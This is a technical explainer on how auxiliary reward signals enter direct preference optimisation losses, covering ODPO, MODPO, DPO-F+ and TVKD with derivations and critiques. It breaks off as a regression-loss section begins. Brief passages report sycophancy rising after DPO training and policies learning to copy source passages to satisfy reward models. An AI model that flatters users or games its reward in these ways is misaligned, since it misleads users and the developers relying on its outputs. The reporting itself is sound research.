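# Auxiliary reward signals in direct preference optimisation for language models

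## How direct preference optimisation works and where a second signal can enter

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO doesn't need the scoring model because it can use the language model's own probabilities in place of the score.

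Several groups have since put a second learned signal back into DPO. It may be the score of a frozen reward model, a stronger "teacher" model's estimate of how well an answer is going, correction terms fitted during training, or a quantity computed from the language model's internal features. Each is an auxiliary signal, meaning a learned quantity, other than the reward implied by the model's own probabilities, that changes what DPO training rewards. The form of the DPO loss, derived below, determines where such a signal can enter.

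### Preference pairs and reward models

A pretrained language model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate sample answers. Post-training can also use comparisons, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for winner, l for loser). A person or another language model can pick the preferred answer.

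To get from comparisons to a number for each answer, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets the probability of the judge's choice at

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and DPO depends on that fact. The model is a simplification, though. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists several ways in which real preferences depart from it: they shift with context and framing, they compress many qualities into one number, and they can run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over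 A), which no assignment of single scores can reproduce.

In classical RLHF an explicit reward model, r_φ, learns such scores. It is often a copy of the SFT model with a linear layer on top that outputs one number, and its training minimises −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)), averaged over the pairs. A second stage then trains the policy π_θ, the language model itself, which gives a probability π_θ(y|x) to each answer. The aim is to maximise

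(average of r_φ(x, y) over the policy's answers) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could move towards kinds of answers the reward model wasn't trained on, where its scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The usual optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. It needs new answers from the policy, each with a score, throughout training, which is slow and often unstable.

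### Deriving the loss

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, and the derivation starts there. For one prompt and any reward function r, the best policy maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over its own answers. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ].

The denominator is the reference model's probability, reweighted by reward. These reweighted values do not add up to 1, so the next step is to divide them by their sum,

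Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and a proper probability distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The optimal policy is therefore

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

An extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an answer's odds against any other answer by about 2.7 when β = 0.1, but by only 1.1 when β = 1.

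As it stands the formula is of little practical use, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Anyone who knows the optimal policy thus knows the reward, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is the probability of the judge's choice, written entirely in terms of policies. The last step replaces the unknown π_r with the trainable π_θ and fits it to the data by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

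L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

averaged over the pairs. Each β log(…) term is the implicit reward of an answer. The difference between the two is the implicit margin, m for short, so the loss is simply −log σ(m).

Computing the DPO loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, each summed over the tokens (word pieces) of an answer. The two from the reference model never change, so developers can compute them once before training starts. This halves peak memory use, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DPO requires no sampling and no separate scoring model.

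### What one training step does

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

∇_θ L_DPO = −β · σ(−m) · [∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) scales this change. It is close to 1 when the policy's implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the language model could degenerate.

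In this example, β = 0.1 and the reference model gives log-probabilities of −40 for the preferred response and −38 for the rejected one. Partway through training, the policy gives −42 and −35. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−42 + 40) = −0.2 and 0.1 × (−35 + 38) = 0.3, so m = −0.5. The policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, the weight is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is 0.97. The table compares this state with three others and gives each shift in log-probability relative to the reference model.

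| State of the policy | Shift for y_w | Shift for y_l | Margin m | Weight σ(−m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Wrong order | −2 | +3 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Right order | +5 | −10 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Right order, both answers less likely | −5 | −20 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although the preferred answer has become more probable in one and less probable in the other, because the loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. The loss can therefore keep falling during likelihood displacement, in which preferred answers become less probable while the margin grows.

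### Why add a signal, and where

A binary label shows which answer was preferred but not by how much. A pair that sets a sound answer against a dangerous one gets the same label and the same loss function as a pair of sound answers that differ only in a turn of phrase. The weight σ(−m) varies between pairs, but it reflects how far the policy has already separated the two answers, not how much better one of them is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the strength of a preference would show up in how a large panel of judges split, which one label per pair can't show.

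The policy's own reward may also be wrong. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function, some model has an implicit reward that matches it up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The proof allows any conceivable model, but a real network has a fixed set of parameters, and possibly no setting of them yields the true reward (misspecification).

With m for the implicit margin, an auxiliary signal has six ways in:

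- As an offset inside the sigmoid, it changes the loss to −log σ(m + c), where the sign of c decides whether the pair counts as partly settled already or needs a wider margin than before.
- As a regression target, it replaces the logistic loss with a squared error such as (m − Δ)², so that training fits the margin to a number Δ, for instance the difference between a reward model's two scores.
- As a weight on the pair, it changes the loss to −w · log σ(m), with a larger w for pairs that should count for more.
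- Through the choice or labelling of pairs, it leaves the loss at −log σ(m) and settles beforehand which answers form a pair and which of them is y_w.
- Through a second loss term, it changes the total to −log σ(m) + λ · L_aux, where L_aux is a separate penalty computed from the signal and λ sets its strength.
- As trainable variables, it adds corrections δ to the two implicit rewards, giving −log σ(m + δ_w − δ_l), and the optimiser adjusts the δ's together with θ.

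Published methods use several of these entry points. Lambert lists DPO with an offset (ODPO), which requires the preferred answer to lead by a set amount; REBEL, which uses the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers; and discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO), in which a reward model labels new pairs during training. Many other DPO variants add no learned signal. For example, identity preference optimisation (IPO) fits the margin to a constant, and SimPO drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over an answer's length and subtracts a fixed target margin.

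Wherever the second signal enters, the auxiliary model that supplies it has usually been trained on its own data. A reward model trained on the same pairs as the policy adds no new labels, but one trained on a large outside set of comparisons adds information from those comparisons to the loss. If the policy then improves, the extra data may account for all of the improvement, even if the method also uses a new formula. This is a practical concern, since Lambert considers the choice among DPO-like algorithms far less important than the starting model and the data.

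UltraFeedback, RewardBench and AlpacaEval recur in the experiments. UltraFeedback (2023) is a preference dataset built from AI feedback on other models' answers, and it was also used to train the UltraRM reward models. RewardBench, released in March 2024, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. A second version followed in June 2025. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how often a chat model's answers beat those of a fixed baseline model, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

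### DPO's place in 2026

DPO caught on in the autumn of 2023, after developers had worked out what data it needed and found that it required surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 were early models trained with it, and Llama 3 Instruct followed. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes a later shift to large-scale reinforcement learning as the centrepiece of post-training from 2025 on, and recipes in 2026 that train many specialist models and merge them into one. Much of that reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether an answer is right.

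Open models still use DPO, as one training stage among several. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints of every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For the reasoning version, each preferred answer came from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and each rejected answer from a small one (Qwen3 0.6B), with no judge comparing the two. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 150,000 such pairs for one epoch. The loss divides each log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens, so its β of 5 is not comparable with the 0.1 in the example above.

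The 7B model averaged 70.1 across ten benchmarks after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added instead, and 74.1 with all three stages. These figures come from single runs, so gaps of about a point are weak evidence. A second, more informative comparison started from a development checkpoint that averaged 70.3. Further SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with the small model's raised it to 72.9, so the useful information was in the contrast between the paired answers. However, the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 79.7 to 75.2 with DPO.

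Models can also learn unintended behaviour from the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7B Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically across its training stages. The rate more than doubled after DPO and remained elevated through RLVR. The DPO data combined 125,000 pairs contrasting a large model's response with a small model's and 125,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4.1. Training on only the GPT-ranked pairs produced less sycophancy than training on only the large-versus-small pairs.

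Other recipes use DPO at different stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes one epoch of length-normalised DPO straight after distillation from a teacher model, before SFT and reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes a recipe with no separate SFT stage, which uses two rounds of DPO as a warm start for reinforcement learning that needs fewer resources. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 8B was trained with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO and a final alignment stage.

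Developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work with checkable outcomes, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide that says the method shapes taste well but correctness poorly. The Olmo 3 results seem to conflict with the claim about correctness, since DPO raised the development model's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems from 58.8 to 66.3. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert, who was a core contributor to Olmo 3, suspects that DPO helps most in recipes like that one, which draw training data from many teacher models, and less in cleaner ones. This could explain the discrepancy. He calls DPO a path to a solid model but not to the best. The same lecture mentions NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, from December 2025, where the auxiliary signal entered through the data. Its developers combined DPO with a related loss on data scored by a generative reward model (a language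 model that writes out its judgement).

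## Adding a learned score inside the preference loss

The offset c in the loss −log σ(m + c) is usually the difference between the scores g(x, y) that a frozen model gives the two answers, either g(x, y_w) − g(x, y_l) or its negative. Published methods differ in which sign they use, and the sign determines whether the policy incorporates the score or leaves it out.

### What an offset does

Take two answers A and B to one prompt, and suppose that judges prefer A with probability p. Let m and c stand for A's lead over B. In a share p of the judgements A wins and the loss is −log σ(m + c). In the rest B wins, both differences change sign, and the loss is −log σ(−(m + c)). The average is

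−p · log σ(m + c) − (1 − p) · log σ(−(m + c)).

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m + c) − p, which is zero when σ(m + c) = p. The best implicit margin is therefore

m* = logit(p) − c, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.75 and no offset, m* is log 3, or 1.10. An offset of +0.5 reduces the margin the policy must supply to 0.60, and an offset of −0.5 increases it to 1.60.

The offset also changes how much each pair affects the policy during training. Since c does not depend on the policy's parameters, each pair's gradient keeps its DPO direction, and only its weight changes, from σ(−m) to σ(−(m + c)). The table gives that weight at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and m = 0.

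| Offset c | Best margin when p = 0.75 | Gradient weight at m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −0.90 | 0.12 |
| +0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 1.60 | 0.62 |
| −2 | 3.10 | 0.88 |

In the top row the best margin, m, is negative, so the policy ends up favouring the answer that three out of four judges rejected. The sum m + c still fits the judges' choices perfectly, but the scoring model is used only during training, so the policy's answers afterwards depend on m alone.

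The same result holds for whole reward functions. If r is the true reward and g is the learned score, adding the score difference to the margin makes the best implicit reward r − g, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so the policy learns the true reward with the score removed. Subtracting the score difference makes the best implicit reward r + g, so the policy learns the score as well as the true reward.

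The formula for m* assumes that the offset changes sign when the label does, as a difference between two scores will. A fixed target margin, like SimPO's, stays the same whichever answer wins. With c = −0.5 in both directions and p = 0.75, the best margin is 1.40, not the 1.60 given by the formula. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes both kinds of offset as one loss with a target margin γ₀, which does not show this difference. The formula also applies only when judges sometimes disagree. If A always wins, logit(p) is infinite and no finite margin is best, so the offset affects the result only through the gradient weights and the point at which training stops.

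### Requiring a larger lead from clear wins

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, used the minus sign to tell strong preferences from weak ones. Their method, ODPO, has the loss

−log σ(m − Δ), with Δ = α · log(score(y_w) − score(y_l)),

where α sets the strength of the offset and α = 0 gives back DPO. They justified it with a model of noisy judgement. If independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution is present in both implicit rewards, the chance that the preferred answer comes out ahead is σ(m), exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that it comes out ahead by more than Δ is σ(m − Δ). ODPO raises that second probability.

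The offset uses the logarithm of d, the gap between the two scores, so a gap below 1 makes the offset negative and lowers the required lead rather than raising it. With α = 1 the loss simplifies to log(1 + d · e^(−m)), and the gradient weight at m = 0 is d/(1 + d). This weight is 0.67 for a gap of 2, 0.50 for a gap of 1, the same as in DPO, and only 0.09 for a gap of 0.1. Amini and colleagues point out that ODPO matches an older technique, the softmax margin, only where the offset is not negative.

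The ODPO sentiment experiment falls largely in the range where this matters. GPT-2 Large completed movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier gave each completion a score between 0 and 2. Under the scoring rule, two completions with the same sentiment can differ by at most 0.5, so ODPO gave every such pair less weight than DPO would. Pairs with opposite sentiment got an offset between 0 and 0.69. By this arithmetic, ODPO worked at least as much by giving near-ties less weight as by requiring a larger margin for clear wins.

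Amini and colleagues trained models with 14 values of β and plotted each model's average reward against its KL divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all the points on the Pareto front (the results that no other run beat on both measures) with 5,000 and with 10,000 preference pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic output from GPT-Neo 2.7B, it produced all of them with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. With the two smaller datasets, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half, while DPO barely changed it.

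In the sentiment test, the same classifier labelled the pairs, supplied the offsets and measured success. DPO received only the order of the classifier's scores, while ODPO also received their size, so ODPO had more information about the quantity being tested. A summarisation experiment with GPT-J 6B was closer to ordinary use, because the score gaps came from human ratings on a seven-point scale and GPT-4 judged the results. ODPO beat DPO in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test prompts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% result is clearly different from an even split.

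An ablation on the movie reviews is consistent with the arithmetic above. With the logarithm of the gap as the offset, models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. With the raw gap, which leaves near-ties at the weight they have in DPO, the same reward required a divergence of about 1. Raising α increased both reward and drift. The scaling of the scores is therefore part of the method, and Amini and colleagues expect the right scaling to differ between tasks.

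Other methods need no outside score. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) derives the required margin from the policy's own margin on a weaker preference, with a stop-gradient applied to the derived value. AuxDPO trains the offsets together with the policy.

### Folding in other goals

If subtracting a score puts it into the policy, developers can use it to teach a goal that the preference labels do not cover. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, built multi-objective DPO (MODPO) on this. Suppose the pairs carry labels for helpfulness, a frozen reward model h scores harmlessness, and a developer wants to give helpfulness a weight w and harmlessness a weight 1 − w. The policy's implicit reward should then equal

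w · r_help(x, y) + (1 − w) · h(x, y),

apart from a term that depends on the prompt alone. Solving for r_help and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model for the helpfulness labels gives the MODPO loss:

−log σ( (1/w) · [ m − (1 − w) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)) ] ).

The prompt term cancels as in DPO. In code, the change adds two lines.

The best margin is now w · logit(p) + (1 − w) · (h_A − h_B). Suppose judges find A more helpful with probability 0.75, and A's harmlessness score is 2 lower than B's. With equal weights the best margin is 0.55 − 1.00 = −0.45, so the policy learns to favour B even though judges usually find A more helpful. With w = 0.8 the margin is 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48, and the policy favours A. By training a separate model for each of a range of weights, a developer can choose the compromise that suits a group of users.

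Zhou and colleagues proved for an arbitrary function g that subtracting g inside the loss does not reduce expressive power, and that the best policy under this loss is optimal for r + g. The proof covers the extreme case of uninformative labels. If a coin toss decides which answer is preferred, p is 0.5, logit(p) is zero, and the best margin equals the difference in scores, so the policy learns only from the frozen score. Zhou and colleagues used this in an experiment with three goals, none of which came from preferences. They randomised the labels and trained the policy with three reward models, for relevance, factuality and completeness.

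In the main MODPO experiment, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained a model with DPO on the harmlessness labels, took its implicit reward as h, and then trained policies on the helpfulness labels. For a controlled test, they used two public reward models trained on the full BeaverTails data to relabel the pairs and later score the results. MODPO's trade-offs between the two goals were at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF, which optimises the weighted sum of rewards with reinforcement learning. MODPO did somewhat better on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness.

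MODPO was compared with two simpler baselines that used the same two sets of labels. One trained a DPO model on each set and averaged the models' parameters. The other trained a single model on both sets and weighted their losses. MODPO beat both at each value of β. Because the labels were the same, this is better evidence for the offset itself than the ODPO results. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on one goal at a time helps because the mixed run has to learn two objectives from noisy labels at once.

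The second task, answering questions from a Wikipedia passage, gives weaker support because the same public reward models, trained on human annotations of errors, both supplied the offset and graded the finished policies. A higher grade could mean better answers or a closer fit to the reward models' quirks. When the error-related rewards were weighted heavily, some policies learned to copy passages, which avoids invented facts and omissions without requiring a good answer.

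The saving in computation is clearer. Training one policy on the safety task took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with multi-objective RLHF. On question answering, it took 9.4 and 34.0. If a reward model has to be trained first, a developer can reuse it for every setting of the weights. It made little difference which label set was turned into a frozen reward, or whether that reward was a DPO model's implicit reward or a linear layer on the model's embeddings.

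### When the sign is reversed

DPO-F+ puts the score in with a plus sign. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correct Patches*, designed it to train models that explain how to repair faulty code. Its loss is

−log σ( m + λ · (r̃(x, y_w) − r̃(x, y_l)) ) + γ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where r̃ is the scaled score of a frozen reward model and λ, which is zero or positive, sets its influence. The final term is an extra penalty for drifting from the reference model. According to Fang and colleagues, the score makes clear wins trigger larger updates and near-ties smaller ones.

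The formula does the opposite. At m = 0 and λ = 1, a clear win with a score lead of 2 gets a gradient weight of 0.12, while a near-tie with a lead of 0.1 gets 0.48. The largest weight, 0.88 for a lead of −2, goes to pairs that the reward model ranks against the label. Some of these pairs will expose instructive errors by the reward model, and others will be mislabelled.

The plus sign also changes the optimal implicit reward to the true reward minus λ · r̃. If the reward model were perfect and λ were 1, the optimal policy would be the reference model. On pairs with random labels, a policy trained this way would learn to prefer the answers that the reward model scores lower, the reverse of what happens in MODPO. Changing the plus to a minus would give the behaviour that Fang and colleagues describe.

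Their results are nonetheless strong. They started from 53 novice programmers' solutions to three introductory problems and altered the code automatically to obtain 534 scripts. Three language models wrote feedback and a corrected program for each script. A response counted as preferred if its program passed all tests and GPT-4 gave the feedback an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 across seven criteria. This gave 6,284 pairs. They trained the reward model on the same pairs as the policy, so it added no new labels. The table shows the results for CodeLlama 7B. Pass@1 is the estimated chance that a single attempt at a corrected program passes its tests.

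| Measure | Before training | DPO | DPO-F+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs where the preferred answer is more probable | 58.9% | 62.1% | 88.3% |
| Pass@1 on novice problems | 8.4% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4 rating of feedback (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.18 | 3.79 |
| Share of choices by 200 developers | 22.6% | 23.1% | 54.3% |
| SWE-bench Lite issues resolved, out of 300 | 6 | 15 | 20 |

The best evidence that the feedback improved comes from the 200 developers, who made 4,000 choices among the three models' responses. GPT-4's ratings are less independent because it applied the same criteria when it helped label the training pairs. For SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, Fang and colleagues trained separately on 300 other issues. A lead of five resolved issues on this benchmark is small enough to be chance.

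The loss as printed does not readily explain the jump from 62.1% to 88.3% in the first row. A reward model trained on the same pairs will rank most of them correctly, so most offsets are positive and most gradient weights fall below DPO's. Fang and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size. The remaining effect is to give more relative weight to pairs that are hard for the reward model, which could help, though for a different reason from the one they give. Their code may also use the opposite sign from the formula. A run with negative λ would settle the question. DPO improved the first measure by only 3 points on the kind of data it was trained for, which suggests a weak baseline.

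### A teacher's value function

The offset can also come from a larger model already trained with DPO. Kwon, Ko and colleagues proposed this in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) for small language models, which they argue learn too little from binary labels. Distillation means training a small "student" model using a large "teacher". Their method, Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), uses the teacher's estimate of how promising a partly written answer is. Many other distillation methods make the student imitate the teacher's probabilities, which can conflict with the preference labels.

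That estimate comes from treating writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is s with a appended. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that a language model's logits, the raw numbers behind its token probabilities, can serve as Q-values. A Q-value is the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state. The value of the state itself then follows from the Q-values of all possible next tokens:

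V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β).

This value is a softened maximum of the Q-values, so a state with several promising continuations gets a higher value than a state with one. With β = 1 and three possible tokens, Q-values of 5, 0 and 0 give a value of 5.01, while Q-values of 5, 5 and 0 give 5.70.

TVKD computes the change in the teacher's value V_φ at every token, ψ(s, a) = V_φ(s′) − V_φ(s), and subtracts the total from the student's implicit reward. Kwon and colleagues drop the reference model from their main formula for simplicity. With the reference model restored, as in their appendix, the loss is

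−log σ( m − α · [Σ ψ over y_w − Σ ψ over y_l] ),

where α sets the strength of the teacher's influence. This is an offset with a minus sign, as in MODPO.

The sums collapse. Suppose the teacher's values along an answer run 4.0, 4.6, 4.3, 5.1. The changes are +0.6, −0.3 and +0.8, and they add up to 1.1, which is simply the last value minus the first. Every value in between occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Both answers start from the same prompt, so the first value cancels between them too. The offset that remains is

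c = −α · (V_φ(end of y_w) − V_φ(end of y_l)).

For all its token-level machinery, TVKD gives each answer one number, the teacher's value at the point where the answer ends.

Adding the same constant to all logits at one state leaves every token probability unchanged but raises V(s) by that constant. Rafailov and colleagues noted this in their 2024 paper and warned that a model's sequence of values may not be smooth as a result. DPO training depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't fix the level of the teacher's values from one state to the next. Part of the value that TVKD uses to measure how promising a state is may therefore be left over from earlier training.

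### Does the optimal policy stay the same?

Kwon and colleagues state that their term guides the student without changing the optimal policy of DPO. They rely on a theorem from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up reinforcement learning. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′ does not change the best policy, where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential, and γ is the discount on future rewards. This is because the potential added at one step is subtracted at the next. Without further assumptions about the task, no other bonus on transitions between states guarantees this.

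When a task ends, however, no later step subtracts the final potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One action leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the other leads to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. The starting potential is 0. Without discounting, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so shaping makes the worse action look better. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential of every goal to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a slightly more general condition, that whatever remains at the end must not depend on the actions.

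The proof in the TVKD appendix correctly reaches a remainder of Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_T is the final state and s_0 the prompt. In text generation, this remainder depends on the actions taken, because the final state contains the prompt and every token of the answer. Each finished answer is therefore a different end state, and a potential that differs between end states is a bonus for particular answers. Kwon and colleagues write that the remainder depends only on the start and end states, "not on the specific actions taken", but the second part of this claim does not hold for text.

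The next step of the proof has the same gap. The shaped Q-value is written as the original Q-value plus the expected Φ(s′) minus Φ(s), and the ranking of actions is said to stay the same. But s′ is the state that the action produces, so Φ(s′) varies with the action and can change the ranking. When the final potential is zero, the correct shaped Q-value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and Φ(s) is the same for every action.

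The guarantee would therefore hold only if the teacher's value were the same for all finished answers, for instance zero. Kwon and colleagues follow the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues in setting the end value to zero for the optimal value function V*, but they do not state this for the teacher's V_φ. One equation in their appendix treats the last token separately, but it adds V_φ(s_t), whereas an end value of zero would require subtracting α · V_φ(s_t). The sums that follow use the ordinary shaping term throughout.

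Setting the teacher's end values to zero would not fix the method. The total for each answer would then be −V_φ(s_0), which is the same for both, so the offset would vanish and the loss would be exactly that of DPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning, shaping can help even when it is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, because the learner receives a reward at every step. The DPO loss uses only the total for each answer, so TVKD cannot both affect training and leave the optimal policy unchanged.

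Suppose judges prefer A with probability 0.75, the teacher's end value is 2 lower for A than for B, and α is 0.7, the best setting in one of the paper's tests. The best margin is then 1.10 − 1.40 = −0.30, so the student learns to favour B. In general, the student's target is the true reward plus α times the teacher's end value. The original DPO proof by Rafailov and colleagues guarantees that two rewards share an optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The end value also depends on the answer, so that guarantee does not apply here.

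One of the paper's analyses confirms that the end values vary. Kwon and colleagues ranked answers by their summed shaping terms and identified the preferred one in 25.8% of cases, against 19.6% for summed log-probabilities. If the end values had been equal, the summed shaping terms would have tied on every pair. Both figures are far below the 50% expected from guessing, and Kwon and colleagues do not comment on this, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well the teacher's values track human preferences.

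According to the paper's limitations section, inaccurate teacher values may lead to suboptimal policies. This is also hard to reconcile with the guarantee, because under the theorem a poor potential could slow learning but would not change the optimum.

Two other methods account for the remainder explicitly. *RED* (2024) divides a reward model's score for a whole answer among its tokens. These token rewards also telescope, but they sum to the original reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the optimal policy is the same as for DPO. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps non-zero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy to speed up learning more. TVKD makes the same trade-off in practice.

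### What TVKD achieved

Without the guarantee, TVKD is a way to add a teacher's judgement to the preference labels, and its results are evidence on whether this helps. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B taught the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Both went through supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and the student then trained on one of two preference datasets, DPO-MIX-7K or HelpSteer2. The teacher's DPO training seems to have used the same preference data as the student's, since the teacher's MT-Bench scores differ between the two datasets. If so, the extra information came from the teacher's larger size and its pretraining, not from additional preference labels.

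The table gives ratings on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions graded out of 10, and win rates on AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4o mini judged both. The win rates are against ADPA, an earlier distillation method in which two versions of the teacher give feedback on the student's own answers.

| Student | MT-Bench, DPO-MIX | MT-Bench, HelpSteer2 | Win rate, DPO-MIX | Win rate, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
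| Fine-tuning only | 3.56 | 3.43 | 43.6% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 3.70 | 3.77 | 47.0% | 44.5% |
| ADPA | 3.73 | 3.57 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| TVKD | 3.97 | 3.98 | 52.2% | 54.9% |

TVKD came first on both measures. Unlike ADPA, it needed no new answers from the student, only the teacher's outputs on the existing pairs. A training run took 2.5 to 3 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The student was still far behind its teacher, which scored 5.74 and 5.63 on MT-Bench.

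The gains were smaller with other pairs of models. A 500-million-parameter student of Mistral 7B scored 3.22 with TVKD and 3.21 with DPO. A 1B student of the same teacher scored 3.38 against 3.28, and a 3B student of Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.19 against 5.08. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, the student trained on DPO-MIX averaged 41.6 with TVKD and 35.5 with DPO. About four fifths of that gap comes from one test, TruthfulQA, on which the DPO student scored 0.6 and most other students scored close to 29. With HelpSteer2 as the training data, the two averages were within 0.2 points of each other.

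Kwon and colleagues compared other signals from the teacher. They expected signals that depend on the state alone to work better than signals that depend on the chosen token, because only the former satisfy the shaping theorem. The teacher's value function gave an MT-Bench score of 3.97, and the gap between its two most probable tokens gave 3.90. The chosen token's logit gave 3.61 and its log-probability 3.43. But the average Q-value, which also depends on the state alone, gave only 3.45. Both kinds of signal enter the loss in much the same way, as one summed score per answer, so the result depends on how good that score is.

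The teacher's training affected the student's score. A student trained on HelpSteer2 scored 3.98 on MT-Bench with a DPO-trained teacher and 3.96 with the publicly released instruction-tuned model as teacher. With a teacher trained only by supervised fine-tuning, it scored 3.73, slightly below the 3.77 that DPO reached without a teacher.

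## Training the policy to match reward differences

A score difference can also replace the binary label altogether. Let Δ stand for an explicit reward model's score of one answer minus its score of the other. With m for the implicit margin, as before, the loss on a pair is

(m − Δ)².

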